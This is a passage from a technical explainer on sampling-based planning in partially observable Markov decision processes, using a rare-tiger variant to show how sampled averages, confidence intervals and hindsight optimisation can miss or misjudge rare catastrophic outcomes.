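# Sampling-based planning under partial observability and rare catastrophic outcomes

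## Choosing actions when the state is hidden and a disaster is unlikely

Planning under partial observability is the problem of choosing actions when the decision-maker, or agent, cannot see the full state of its surroundings and must infer it from incomplete or noisy observations. It arises in robot control, medical diagnosis and resource management, and its standard mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Only small POMDPs can be solved exactly, so sampling-based planners simulate a limited number of possible futures, average each plan's results, and act on the plan with the best average.

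Such an average is harder to trust when one outcome is very unlikely and very bad than when all outcomes are of roughly the same size. Luo, Bai and colleagues, in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, give the example of an autonomous vehicle driving among pedestrians. Hitting one is unlikely but would have severe consequences, and a planner that never simulates the collision will often choose an inferior plan.

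### Hidden states and beliefs

A POMDP describes the world at any moment by a state s, which contains everything relevant to the decision. The agent picks an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives an observation z and a reward. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2008), in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, write the model as a tuple (S, A, T, R, Z, O). S, A and Z are the sets of possible states, actions and observations. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. O(s′, a, z) is the probability of observing z after action a leads to s′. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, with penalties as negative rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

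Since the agent never sees s, it can rely only on its history of past actions and observations, which grows with every step. A belief summarizes this history more compactly as a probability distribution b over the states, where b(s) is the probability that the true state is s given the whole history. An agent with the correct belief would learn nothing more about the current state from its history.

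Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, reject planning from only the most probable state because an agent has to take its own degree of uncertainty into account. A lost robot may do best to look for a landmark or ask for directions, but it cannot know that it is lost if it keeps only a best guess of its location. Rare disasters add another reason, since a best guess leaves out every unlikely state, including the dangerous ones.

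After each action and observation the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule. It first works out where the action is likely to have taken the world, then multiplies the probability of each resulting state by the probability of the actual observation in that state, and finally rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, z) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(z | b, a)

The denominator is the overall probability of observing z after action a under the old belief, and its only job is the rescaling.

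Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the belief update with a robot in a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts with a belief of one third on each of the three ordinary cells. It tries to move east, but with probability 0.1 it moves west instead (at either end, a move into the wall leaves it in place). If it does not see the goal, its belief in cells 1, 2 and 4 becomes 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, its belief becomes 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot is now fairly confident that it is at the east end, but it still gives every ordinary cell some probability because its moves may have failed.

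### Policies, returns and values

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the next action for every history, or equivalently for every belief. Unlike a fixed list of actions, it can react to what the agent observes, as in "listen, and open the door only if all is quiet." Gathering information needs no special treatment in this framework, because any value in an action that only improves the agent's belief comes from the better actions that follow.

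The return is the total reward along one future. Most work on POMDPs multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1, so that distant rewards count for less and infinite sums stay finite. The value of a policy is its expected return, the average over all possible futures weighted by their probabilities:

V_π(b) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | starting belief b, policy π ]

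An optimal policy has the highest value that any policy can reach, and finding one is very hard in general. Ross and colleagues recall that planning for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. For an unlimited number of steps, they recall, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. Even with only 3 actions and 2 possible observations, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, different histories of ten steps.

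Online planning reduces computation by planning only from the agent's current belief. The agent takes one action, receives an observation, updates its belief and plans again. Each decision still involves a very large number of possible futures, and the planner often has only a fraction of a second to consider them.

### A planner that averages simulated futures

Sampling replaces the full set of futures with a manageable number of random ones. It needs a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and draws the next state, observation and reward with the right probabilities. In *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, Silver and Veness treat the simulator as a black box that the planner calls repeatedly, without needing explicit T or O. In its most basic form, their method tries each action in many simulations, continues each simulation with a default policy, and selects the action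 with the highest mean return.

*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) makes the role of chance more explicit. Its simulator takes random numbers as input instead of generating them. For example, if an action leads to one state with probability 1/3 and to another with probability 2/3, the simulator takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns the first state if the number is at most 1/3, and the second otherwise. Once the numbers are fixed, the simulator is deterministic. A scenario is a starting state, drawn from the belief, together with the list of random numbers that determines every later outcome.

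The simplest sampling planner then works as follows. It draws K scenarios. It runs every candidate policy in all K of them and records the return Gᵢ(π) of policy π in scenario i. Its estimate of the policy's value is the plain average

V̂_π = (1/K) · Σᵢ Gᵢ(π)

and it executes the first action of the policy with the highest estimate. During a run the policy receives only the simulated observations, never the starting state or the random numbers themselves. All candidates face the same K futures, so no plan scores better than another merely because it met with kinder random numbers.

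Practical planners organise this computation as a tree search to avoid running every policy separately, but they still rely on the average. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) describes such planners as approximating values by the mean of simulated rewards. Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016) report in *DESPOT* that a K as small as 500 scenarios can work well for some large POMDPs. They also prove that, with enough scenarios, a policy's estimated value converges to its true value, but they warn that a policy that is best for a finite set of scenarios may not be best in general, since most scenarios are not in the set.

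### Bias and variance

An estimator is a procedure that estimates an unknown quantity from random samples. Its errors can come from bias or variance. Bias is the difference between the estimator's average result over many repetitions and the true value. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around that average.

One way to estimate the mean roll of a fair die, which is 3.5, is to roll it K times and average the results. This estimator has no bias, because its estimates average 3.5 over many repetitions. Its variance is σ²/K, where σ² is the variance of a single roll, about 2.9. The typical error (the square root of the estimator's variance) is therefore about 1.2 with two rolls and 0.12 with two hundred, so rolling a hundred times as often makes the error ten times smaller.

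Another estimator is the larger of two rolls of the die. It averages 4.47 over many repetitions, so its bias is 0.97. Averaging a thousand repetitions removes most of the scatter but does not reduce the bias.

The planner's average is unbiased for a single policy fixed in advance, provided that the simulator and the belief are correct and each simulation runs to its end. Ng and Jordan cut their simulations off after H steps, which introduces a small bias, and they choose H to keep that bias below a limit of ε/2. With γ = 0.95, rewards and penalties of at most 10, and a limit of 0.5, the formula gives 117 steps. If the largest reward or penalty is 10,000 instead, it gives 252. The simulations become only a little more than twice as long when the largest reward or penalty grows a thousandfold, so a planner can control this error with modest computation even when a disaster is possible.

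### The rare-tiger problem

In a well-known POMDP test problem from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The tiger is initially equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the door without the tiger gives a reward of 10, and opening the other gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side with probability 0.85 and the wrong side otherwise.

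Luo and colleagues created a rare disaster by setting the probability that the tiger is behind the right door to 0.01 and the penalty for opening that door on the tiger to 10,000. They later tested planners on this version. Opening a tiger-free door still gives a reward of 10, and opening the left door on the tiger still gives a penalty of 100. Their problem resets after a door is opened. The calculations below use a simpler version, without discounting, that ends when a door is opened.

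Suppose the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left. Two explanations are possible. The tiger may be on the left and the sound correct, which has probability 0.99 × 0.85 = 0.8415, or the tiger may be on the right and the sound wrong, which has probability 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a tiger on the right as

0.0015 / (0.0015 + 0.8415) ≈ 0.00178

A second sound from the left lowers the chance of a tiger on the right to 0.000314. If p is the current value of that chance, opening the right door has an expected return of 10(1 − p) − 10,000p, excluding the cost of any listening already done.

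| Evidence so far | Chance of a tiger on the right | Expected return of opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | −90.1 |
| One left sound | 0.00178 | −7.8 |
| Two left sounds | 0.000314 | +6.9 |

The expected return changes sign where p is about 0.001. After one left sound, the agent can be more than 99.8% sure that the right door is safe, yet opening it still has a negative expected return. The gain of 10 contributes almost the same amount in all three rows, so nearly all of the change in expected return comes from the disaster, even though the evidence makes it less and less likely.

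Zero is not available in this problem, however, because the agent must either open a door or take a penalty to listen again. It must therefore choose between policies, and in particular decide how much evidence to require before opening a door. The table below compares rules of the form "listen until left sounds outnumber right sounds by n, then open the right door", where the agent opens the left door instead if right sounds lead by five first. The expected returns include the penalty for listening. The third column shows what they would be if meeting the tiger behind the right door carried no penalty.

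| Required lead n | Chance of the disaster | Expected return if the disaster cost nothing | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open at once) | 1 in 100 | 9.9 | −90.1 |
| 1 | 1 in 570 | 8.5 | −9.1 |
| 2 | 1 in 3,200 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 18,000 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 103,000 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Without the disaster, every additional sound wastes money, and the best rule is to open the right door at once. When the disaster is included, the best of these rules is to wait for a lead of three. The choice between a lead of two and a lead of three depends on an event that happens once in 3,200 runs under the lead-of-two rule, too rarely to appear reliably among 500 scenarios.

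A planner that works from samples will almost never get these values exactly right, and it does not need to. If it estimated 4.6 for the rule with a lead of three, it would be off by half a point but would still rank that rule first, provided the other estimates were accurate. But if it estimated 9.9 for opening at once, the agent would open at once and face the tiger in one run out of a hundred.

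## Why an unbiased average can still mislead about a rare disaster

Suppose an agent in the rare-tiger problem has heard one sound from the left and is considering only one plan, opening the right door. The chance of a tiger behind it is now 0.00178, and the plan's true value is −7.8. The agent estimates that value by drawing K scenarios and averaging their returns. With only one plan to judge, it cannot make the separate mistake of choosing a plan because its estimate happens to be too high. The estimate is unbiased, but it still comes out at +10 in 41% of samples of 500 scenarios.

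### Right on average, wrong in the sample at hand

Each scenario returns 10 if the door is safe and −10,000 if the tiger is there. If M of the K scenarios contain the tiger, the estimate is

V̂ = 10 − 10,010 · M/K

Over repeated sampling, M averages Kp, so V̂ averages 10 − 10,010p, which is the true value of −7.8. This average does not depend on K, so the estimator is unbiased for any number of scenarios, including one. With a single scenario, it gives +10 about 99.8% of the time and −10,000 otherwise. Nobody would act on such an estimate, so being unbiased is not enough to make an estimate safe to act on.

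An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but an agent makes its decision from only one set of samples. If 1,000 agents in this position each draw 100 scenarios, about 837 will draw no tiger and estimate +10, which is 17.8 too high. The other 163 will draw at least one tiger and estimate −90 or less, which is at least 82 too low. The 1,000 estimates average close to the true value of −7.8, but each one misses it by more than 17 points.

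The errors cancel in the average, but each agent acts on its own estimate. If every agent with a positive estimate opens the door, 837 agents make a mistake. The other 163 refuse, as they would have done with a correct estimate of −7.8. Their estimates are too low, which brings the average down to the correct value but doesn't prevent any of the 837 mistakes.

With 500 scenarios the errors are less lopsided, though still large.

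| Tigers among 500 scenarios | Probability | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | +10.0 |
| 1 | 36.6% | −10.0 |
| 2 | 16.3% | −30.0 |
| 3 or more | 6.1% | −50.1 or less |

One tiger more or less moves the estimate by 20 points, so whether the door looks good or bad depends on a single scenario.

### How many scenarios it takes to draw the disaster

If a plan meets the disaster with probability p, each scenario misses it with probability 1 − p. The probability of omission, in which all K independent scenarios miss it, is therefore

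Pr(omission) = (1 − p)ᴷ

If each of K independently sampled scenarios has probability p of containing a disaster, the chance that none contains one is (1 − p)^K. To keep this chance at or below a chosen limit δ, the planner needs K ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), which is close to ln(1/δ)/p when p is small. For a 99% chance of sampling at least one disaster, it needs about 4.6/p scenarios.

| Evidence so far | Chance of a tiger on the right | Omission, K = 100 | Omission, K = 500 | Scenarios for a 99% chance of a tiger |
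|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 37% | 0.7% | about 460 |
| One left sound | 0.00178 | 84% | 41% | about 2,590 |
| Two left sounds | 0.000314 | 97% | 85% | about 14,600 |

Before any evidence, a set of 500 scenarios almost always includes at least one with the tiger behind the right door. After one sound from the left, the set often includes none, even though opening the right door still has a negative expected return.

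The p in the formula is the probability that the plan being evaluated leads to disaster, which can be much smaller than the probability of the dangerous state. For example, an agent that has heard nothing yet might evaluate the plan "listen once, and open the right door if the sound comes from the left." The tiger is behind the right door in five of its 500 scenarios on average, but the plan opens that door only if the sound is also wrong. The joint probability of the two events is 0.0015, so there is a 47% chance that none of the 500 scenarios includes both. Risk can also build up in longer simulations. A risk of 1 in 100,000 per step, for example, comes to about 1 in 1,000 over a hundred steps, and 61% of the time none of 500 scenarios would include the disaster.

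The formula also holds only if the scenarios are independent. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) notes that without independence, an average may never approach the true mean, however many draws it includes. If the planner drew one starting state and simulated 500 futures from it, the tiger would be behind the right door in all of them or in none. The probability of omission would then be 99.8% instead of 41%.

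The estimate can still be poor even when the sample includes a tiger. With 2,590 scenarios, each tiger lowers the average by only 3.9 points, so a sample with one or two tigers still gives a positive estimate. The chance of drawing two or fewer tigers is 16%. A single scenario's return has a standard deviation of about 422, so reducing the average's typical error to one point would take about 178,000 scenarios.

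### A sample without the disaster looks certain

When disasters are rare, the spread within a sample is an unreliable guide to how far its average may be from the true value. The usual measure is the standard error, which is the standard deviation within the sample divided by √K, where K is the number of draws. The common 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the average. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent draws approximately follow a bell curve. This approximation is poor when the sample contains few disasters or none.

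If no scenario contains the tiger, all 500 returns equal 10. The sample variance and standard error are then zero, so the confidence interval runs from +10 to +10. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes the same failure in tests of language models, where the interval has zero width if a model answers every question correctly or every one wrongly.

With one tiger in the sample, the estimate is −10, which is 2.2 points off, and the standard error is 20, close to its true value of 18.9. With no tiger in the sample, the estimate is 17.8 points off, but its standard error is zero. A planner that sampled until the standard error was small would therefore stop almost immediately if its first few scenarios contained no tiger.

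Most plans have returns that vary for ordinary reasons, so a sample without the disaster usually has a small variance instead of zero variance. The small variance is no more informative about the disaster than zero would be. Under the rule "open the right door once left sounds lead by two," for example, the number of sounds differs from run to run. About 86% of samples of 500 scenarios contain no disaster, and in those samples the interval is only about 0.3 wide and lies around 7.1, although the rule's true value is 4.0.

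Resampling does not help. The bootstrap, a widely used resampling method, draws new samples from the existing one and measures how much their averages differ. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) notes that one common version, the BCa bootstrap, never gives an interval that reaches beyond the smallest and largest sampled values, and has no well-defined interval when all values are equal. The paper adds that one would not normally want an interval for a sample of equal values, but a planner facing a rare disaster often gets such samples.

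### Intervals that use the range of possible returns

The missing information has to come from outside the sample. If the planner's model guarantees that returns lie between −10,000 and +10, several statistical inequalities can be used to calculate how low the true value could be before a sample with no disaster would be very unlikely. They are easiest to state for a loss Z that runs from 0 for a safe door to 1 for a tiger. Multiplying by the range of 10,010 converts the result back to the scale of returns.

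Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range and the number of draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean of Z exceeds the sample average by no more than

√( ln(1/δ) / 2K )

For δ = 0.05 and K = 500, the margin is 0.055, or 548 points of return. It is this wide because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that the range permits, even when the sampled returns vary much less.

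Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a bound that uses the sample variance V as well:

√( 2V ln(2/δ) / K ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(K − 1))

When the sample omits the disaster, the sample variance V is zero, and so is the first term. The second term, which allows for the possibility that the sample variance is too low, is still 173 points for 500 scenarios.

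The kl inequality, which Seldin also presents, is tighter still for this problem. It rules out any true frequency that would make the observed frequency too unlikely. When the event has not occurred, the bound reduces to p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/K), which leaves a margin of 60 points.

| Method | Lower 95% limit on the return after 500 clean draws | Clean draws needed before the limit rises above zero |
|---|---|---|
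| Standard error | +10 | 2 |
| Hoeffding | −538 | about 1.5 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | −163 | about 8,600 |
| kl inequality | −50 | about 3,000 |

The true value, −7.8, lies above all three range-based limits and below the limit from the standard error. The range-based limits differ partly because their margins shrink at different rates. Quadrupling the number of clean draws halves Hoeffding's margin but cuts the other two to about a quarter of their size.

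The kl inequality works well here because a safe door gives the best possible return. Seldin points out that the inequality can be loose when returns cluster in the middle of their range. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) studies an interval that keeps the faster rate even then. If all K values equal μ on a scale from 0 to 1, the interval's lower end is μ · α^(1/K), where α is the permitted error probability. For 500 safe doors and α = 0.05, this gives the same limit of −50.

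These limits assume that the planner fixed both the plan and K before it saw the sample, and that the range is correct. If a planner took the worst return in its sample as the worst possible one, both the range and the interval would have zero width after 500 safe doors.

### What zero disasters in K draws can show

If an event has not occurred in K independent draws, the kl upper 95% confidence limit on its probability p is about 3/K. This approximation is called the rule of three. It comes from setting the probability of no occurrences, (1 − p)ᴷ, equal to 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ ln(20)/K ≈ 3/K.

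Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients, at a time when some surgeons were reporting no deaths or complications from endoscopic operations. After the planner's 500 draws without a tiger, the probability of one could still be as high as about 0.006. At that probability, the expected loss is about 60, six times what the agent would gain from a safe door.

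Treating an upper limit on risk as an estimate can lead to bad choices. After two left sounds, opening the right door is worth +6.9, but 500 draws without a disaster still leave the lower limit on its value at −50, because the limit depends on the number of draws and not on what the agent has heard. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, raise this objection to the rule of three in medicine. In one example, a new X-ray contrast agent causes no serious reaction in 167 patients, and the rule puts the risk at up to 1.8%. The old contrast agent had a known risk of 0.15%. When Winkler and colleagues start by expecting the new one to be about as risky as the old one, their upper limit falls to 0.11%.

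They also show that a cautious estimate can lead someone to underestimate a risk. A screening programme had produced about 13,000 correct negative results when a newborn tested positive for a rare disorder. Using the rule's upper limit for the false positive rate gives a 1.8% chance that the child has the disorder, while using their best estimate of that rate gives 5.3%. A planner can make a similar mistake if it uses the upper limit for one action's risk and the plain average for another's, because it may then choose the riskier action.

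Winkler and colleagues prefer to combine the clean record with prior knowledge, but without such knowledge the method gives no firm answer. Suppose the planner treats every value of p as equally likely before it draws. After 500 clean draws, its average estimate of p is 1/502, and it values opening the door at −9.9. Under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, the value is almost exactly zero. Priors with even more weight at the extremes bring it close to +10. The same sample can therefore support refusing, indifference or opening, depending on the choice of prior, which the planner cannot check against the sample.

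In the two-door problem, the agent can avoid this problem because its belief gives it p directly. This is rarely possible in larger problems. The probability of a collision, for example, may depend on dozens of simulated steps, and the planner samples because it cannot calculate that probability directly. Even then, a rough accident rate from another source can be more informative about the danger than a few hundred sampled scenarios without an accident.

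### When omission does no harm

Leaving out a disaster of probability p and severity L raises a plan's estimated value by pL. This matters only if it changes which plan looks best. Suppose plan A beats plan B by Δ when the disaster is left out, but A's probability of disaster is higher by d. The omission leads to the wrong choice only if dL is larger than Δ. If both plans carry the same risk, the ranking does not change.

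In the rare-tiger problem, a planner that never samples the right-hand tiger ranks some listening rules correctly and others incorrectly. Waiting for a lead of four instead of three adds 1.4 points of listening losses and reduces expected disaster losses by about 0.5 points, so the planner correctly prefers three. Waiting for a lead of three instead of two also adds 1.4 points of listening losses, but because it reduces expected disaster losses by about 2.6 points, the planner would wrongly choose two. If the penalty for the right-hand tiger were 100 instead of 10,000, opening at once would be the best of these rules, and the planner would lose nothing by missing the tiger.

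The same comparison gives a rough sample size. A disaster with penalty L can affect a choice with gap Δ only if its probability is above about Δ/L, and 4.6 · L/Δ scenarios give at least a 99% chance of drawing any particular disaster above that threshold. For a penalty of 10,000 and a gap of 10, that is 4,600 scenarios. If the penalty were a thousand times larger, the planner would need a thousand times as many scenarios, because much rarer disasters could then affect the choice.

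### Does replanning correct the error?

Online planners draw new scenarios at every step, so a disaster missing from one sample may appear in a later one. The agent can then avoid the disaster only if it can still undo its first mistake.

In the rare-tiger problem, replanning can correct only one kind of sampling error. An agent that samples too many tigers listens again, loses one point, and can reconsider at the next step, but an agent that samples none opens the door. More decisions can also increase the risk. If the next two sounds are one from the right and one from the left, the probability of a tiger returns to 0.00178, and the agent again has a 41% chance of drawing no tiger. Over two such decisions, the chance of drawing no tiger at least once is 65%.

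Experiments by Luo and colleagues support this. They tested DESPOT, a planner that replans at every step. On their version of the rare-tiger problem, its average return was −2.20 with 500 scenarios, while a variant that samples dangerous states more often came close to the optimum with only 32. In another task, a robot searches a field for landmines, and stepping on one carries a penalty of 1,000 and ends the task. DESPOT averaged −11.09, against −3.45 for one form of the variant, and Luo and colleagues attribute the improvement to fewer explosions. In both tasks the planner drew new scenarios at every step, but these could not undo the result of opening a door or stepping on a mine.

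Their aircraft task leaves more room for correction. An aircraft crosses a grid 30 columns wide towards an obstacle that moves up and down in the last column, and it can shift up or down by one row at each step. Missing a collision in an early sample does little harm, because the aircraft can still steer away later. As it gets closer, a collision that is still possible becomes more likely and therefore easier to sample. DESPOT still did not match the variant with far more scenarios. One likely reason is that some collisions become common in the samples only when too few steps remain to avoid them.

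## Planning as if each sampled future were known in advance

The simplest sampling planner runs whole policies through its scenarios, but there are usually far too many policies to try. With 3 actions and 2 possible observations, a ten-step policy must specify an action for every possible sequence of observations, which allows 3¹⁰²³ different policies. Within a single scenario, every random outcome is already fixed, so a plan is just a list of ten actions, and there are only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of these. Hindsight optimisation reduces the search by solving each scenario separately, but its plans then depend on knowledge the agent will not have when it acts.

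### Solving each scenario separately

The method scores each possible first action as follows.

1. Draw K scenarios from the current belief.
2. Take one candidate first action and apply it in every scenario.
3. In each scenario, find the later actions that give the highest return, using the hidden state and the random numbers of that scenario.
4. Average the K best returns. The average is the score of the first action.
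5. Do the same for every other first action, and execute the one with the highest score.

The agent repeats the procedure before every action. If Gᵢ(a, a₂, a₃, …) is the return of a sequence of actions in scenario i, the score of action a is

Q̂(a) = (1/K) · Σᵢ max Gᵢ(a, a₂, a₃, …)

where the maximum is over the later actions a₂, a₃ and so on.

Step 3 involves no uncertainty, so fast planners for deterministic problems can solve it. *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) applied the method to planning problems with goals, after others had used it successfully in online scheduling.

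The first action is the same in all K scenarios, as it must be because the agent cannot tell them apart. But later actions can differ between two scenarios even if the agent would have observed exactly the same things in both, which is impossible for a real policy.

### Why the score is too high

Take any policy π that begins with action a. In each scenario it produces some sequence of actions, so its return there is at most the best return of any sequence. Averaging over all possible futures preserves the inequality, and because it holds for every policy, it also holds for the best one:

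max E[G(π)] ≤ E[max G(π)]

The left side is the true value of starting with a. The right side is the hindsight value, the average of the best return achievable in each scenario when that scenario is known in advance. The two are equal only if a single policy is best in practically every scenario. Otherwise the score is biased upward, and drawing more scenarios brings it closer to the hindsight value instead of the true value.

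Lecture slides by Helmert and Keller (2019), *Asymptotically Suboptimal Monte-Carlo Methods*, contain a small example in which the agent can observe the full state and only future outcomes are uncertain. One action costs 6. Another leads to a choice between a sure cost of 10 and a gamble that costs 20 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The gamble has an expected cost of 8, so the agent should take the first action. But a planner that knows each sampled future in advance gambles only in the 60% of futures where the gamble costs nothing, and takes the sure cost of 10 in the rest. Its estimate for the second action therefore converges to 4, which is less than 6, so it chooses the wrong action even with unlimited samples.

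### A room with no time to listen

The same bias can make the planner overlook a disaster that it has sampled many times. Suppose an agent can either take a sure reward of 5 or enter a room with the two doors of the rare-tiger problem, where it must open one without listening. Opening the right door is worth −90.1, as before, and opening the left door is worth −98.9. The room is therefore worth −90.1, and the agent should take the 5.

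Hindsight optimisation values the room at +10 because in every scenario it opens the door without the tiger and collects 10. Raising the penalty to ten million would not change this value, since no plan ever incurs the penalty. A larger sample would not change it either. Among 500 scenarios, about five have the tiger behind the right door, and the planner avoids it in each of them. The sample standard error is zero, as it was for samples that left the tiger out, even though this sample includes it.

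A planner that runs fixed policies through the same 500 scenarios errs only when the sample omits the catastrophic outcome, which has a probability of 0.7% here. Using more scenarios lowers that probability. An agent that uses a hindsight planner enters the room every time.

Replanning does not help either. Once the agent is inside, opening a door is the first action, so the planner has to apply the same action in every scenario. With enough scenarios, the scores are close to the correct −90.1 and −98.9, but the agent can no longer take the sure reward.

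### Strategy fusion in card games

Programs for bridge and similar card games have used this method, called perfect information Monte Carlo, for decades. They deal the unseen cards at random many times, solve each deal as if all hands were face up, and play the card with the best average result. Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook calls the approach averaging over clairvoyance.

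Frank and Basin (1996), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, studied how such search behaves in bridge. One fault they identified is strategy fusion, in which the program combines strategies for different deals into one that no player could follow. A declarer can sometimes capture a missing queen by playing through either opponent, provided she guesses correctly who holds it. The program sees all the cards in each sampled deal, so it captures the queen every time. It may then reject a line of play that avoids the guess, much as the hindsight planner rejects the sure 5.

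This assumption can make a planner much less accurate. *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank et al., 1998) tested search methods on a large set of bridge problems. Monte Carlo sampling solved 66% of them, while payoff-reduction minimaxing solved over 95%. Payoff-reduction minimaxing also exposed five errors in the expert text on which the test set was based.

Yet programs of this kind have often played very well. *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling*, by Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, investigates why, using artificial game trees whose properties can be varied. Part of the explanation is that in games such as bridge, every card played reveals something about the hidden hands. The assumption that everything will soon be visible is false at first but becomes nearly true within a few tricks. A wrong guess also usually loses only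 a trick or two, which is far less harmful than meeting the tiger.

*Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) reduces strategy fusion by searching for some moves with the cards still hidden before solving the sampled deals with all cards visible. In the room example, a delay of one move would be enough, because the planner would have to open the same door in every scenario.

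### QMDP and the decision to listen

QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling introduced in 1995, gives the agent slightly less foresight. It assumes that the state becomes fully visible after the next action and remains visible, but that later chance events stay unpredictable. The score of an action is

Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) · Q_MDP(s, a)

where Q_MDP(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in state s and then acting optimally with the state in view. The score is never higher than the hindsight value. In Helmert and Keller's example QMDP gives the correct cost of 8, since the outcome of the gamble is not part of the present state. In the room it gives the same +10 as hindsight optimisation, because the tiger's location is part of the state.

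Even a planner that expects to see the state after one step may choose to gather information. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, conclude that agents using either method will never listen in the tiger problem, but under their own formula listening scores higher than opening a door. In their version, opening the door without the tiger gives a reward of 100, opening the door with the tiger gives 0, and listening gives −1 and always reveals where the tiger is. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, so opening either one scores (100 + 0)/2 = 50, while listening scores −1 + 100 = 99.

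The argument fails because the planner chooses listening whenever it scores higher than the other first actions, even if listening would be useless to an agent that already knows the state. Opening a door before the state is visible scores worse on average. The failure that Arora and colleagues describe does appear if the agent also has a wait action with zero reward. Waiting then scores 0 + 100 = 100 and beats listening by one point. Since waiting leaves the belief unchanged, the planner chooses it again at every later step.

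Hindsight optimisation does well in the rare-tiger problem when listening is allowed. Listening always scores −1 + 10 = 9, while opening the right-hand door scores its true expected return, which is −7.8 after one left sound, 6.9 after two and 9.4 after three. The planner therefore opens the door once left sounds lead by three, as the best rule in the earlier comparison does. It overvalues listening because it assumes the next sound will reveal where the tiger is, but this error keeps both doors closed a little longer. In the room, the same optimism has the opposite effect, because postponing the choice of a door means giving up the safe option.

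These scores assume that the planner averages over the exact belief. Even with 500 sampled scenarios, there is a 41% chance after one left sound that none of them has the tiger behind the right door. Opening that door then scores 10 and listening scores 9, so the agent opens it.

Arora and colleagues also describe a search task in which hindsight optimisation actually fails. A drone starts in the middle of a grid of nine cells, with a car in one of the other eight. Reaching the car earns a reward of 100, each other move subtracts 1, and rising to see where the car is subtracts 2. An agent that rises first earns 96 on average, whereas hindsight optimisation earns 34.125, the average for a drone that checks three of the eight cells one after another and then flies home.

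This loss comes from a difference of only 0.5 between two scores. The same formula gives 96.5 for moving to a neighbouring cell and 96 for rising, because a drone that knew the car's location could still reach it with little added penalty after a first move in the wrong direction. If the penalty for rising were 1 instead of 2, rising would score 97 and the planner would look first. Whether such a planner gathers information can therefore depend on a difference that has little to do with the information's value.

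### When the ranking survives

A planner can choose the right action even when its scores are wrong, as long as the best action still scores highest. If hindsight raised the score of every action by 50 points, the choice would stay the same. Yoon and colleagues defend the method on this basis and identify a class of problems in which it is guaranteed to work.

Their guarantee applies to tasks in which the agent either reaches a goal or fails. Suppose some first action can be followed by a policy that is certain to reach the goal within the planning horizon. If the outcomes of different actions are independent and the planner samples enough futures, it will choose such an action over any that leaves a risk of failure.

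A risky action scores below 1 even with hindsight. If no policy is certain to succeed, every choice the agent could make has some unlucky outcome that keeps the goal out of reach. If outcomes are independent, there is a positive probability that all of these unlucky outcomes occur in the same future. Even an agent with perfect foresight could not reach the goal in that future.

The argument fails when different actions share the same random numbers. Suppose a single coin toss decides which of two gates is open. Every future contains an open gate, so the pair scores 1 in hindsight, but an agent that must choose a gate without seeing the toss gets through only half the time. The tiger's location has the same effect, since it makes one door safe and the other dangerous. Hidden states generally tend to correlate the results of different actions.

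The scenarios in PEGASUS can create such ties even without a hidden state. If each scenario has one random number per step, all the actions available at that step share it. This makes comparisons between fixed policies fairer, but in hindsight optimisation it can make a choice between two risky options look like a single certain option.

Even with independence, the scores can be inaccurate, and the guarantee may require many futures to have any effect. Suppose a route leads to ten gates, each open with an independent probability of one half, and the agent can try only one. The agent has a 50% chance of getting through. But if it knew each future in advance, it would fail only when all ten gates were closed, so the route's score is 1,023/1,024. With 30 sampled futures, there is a 97% chance that every one contains an open gate, in which case the route scores the same as one that is certain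 to succeed.

Yoon and colleagues used 30 futures in their experiments on benchmarks from planning competitions. On many problems their planner outperformed others, including FF-Replan, which had won the 2004 probabilistic planning competition. The planner showed a different weakness on Zenotravel, an air-transport problem, where plans needed low-probability outcomes that the sampled futures rarely contained. When it drew all outcomes of an action with equal probability instead, it solved 26 of 30 trials. Changing the sampling distribution fixed this problem, but changing how often the planner draws the tiger would not lower the room's score.

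### The anticipatory gap

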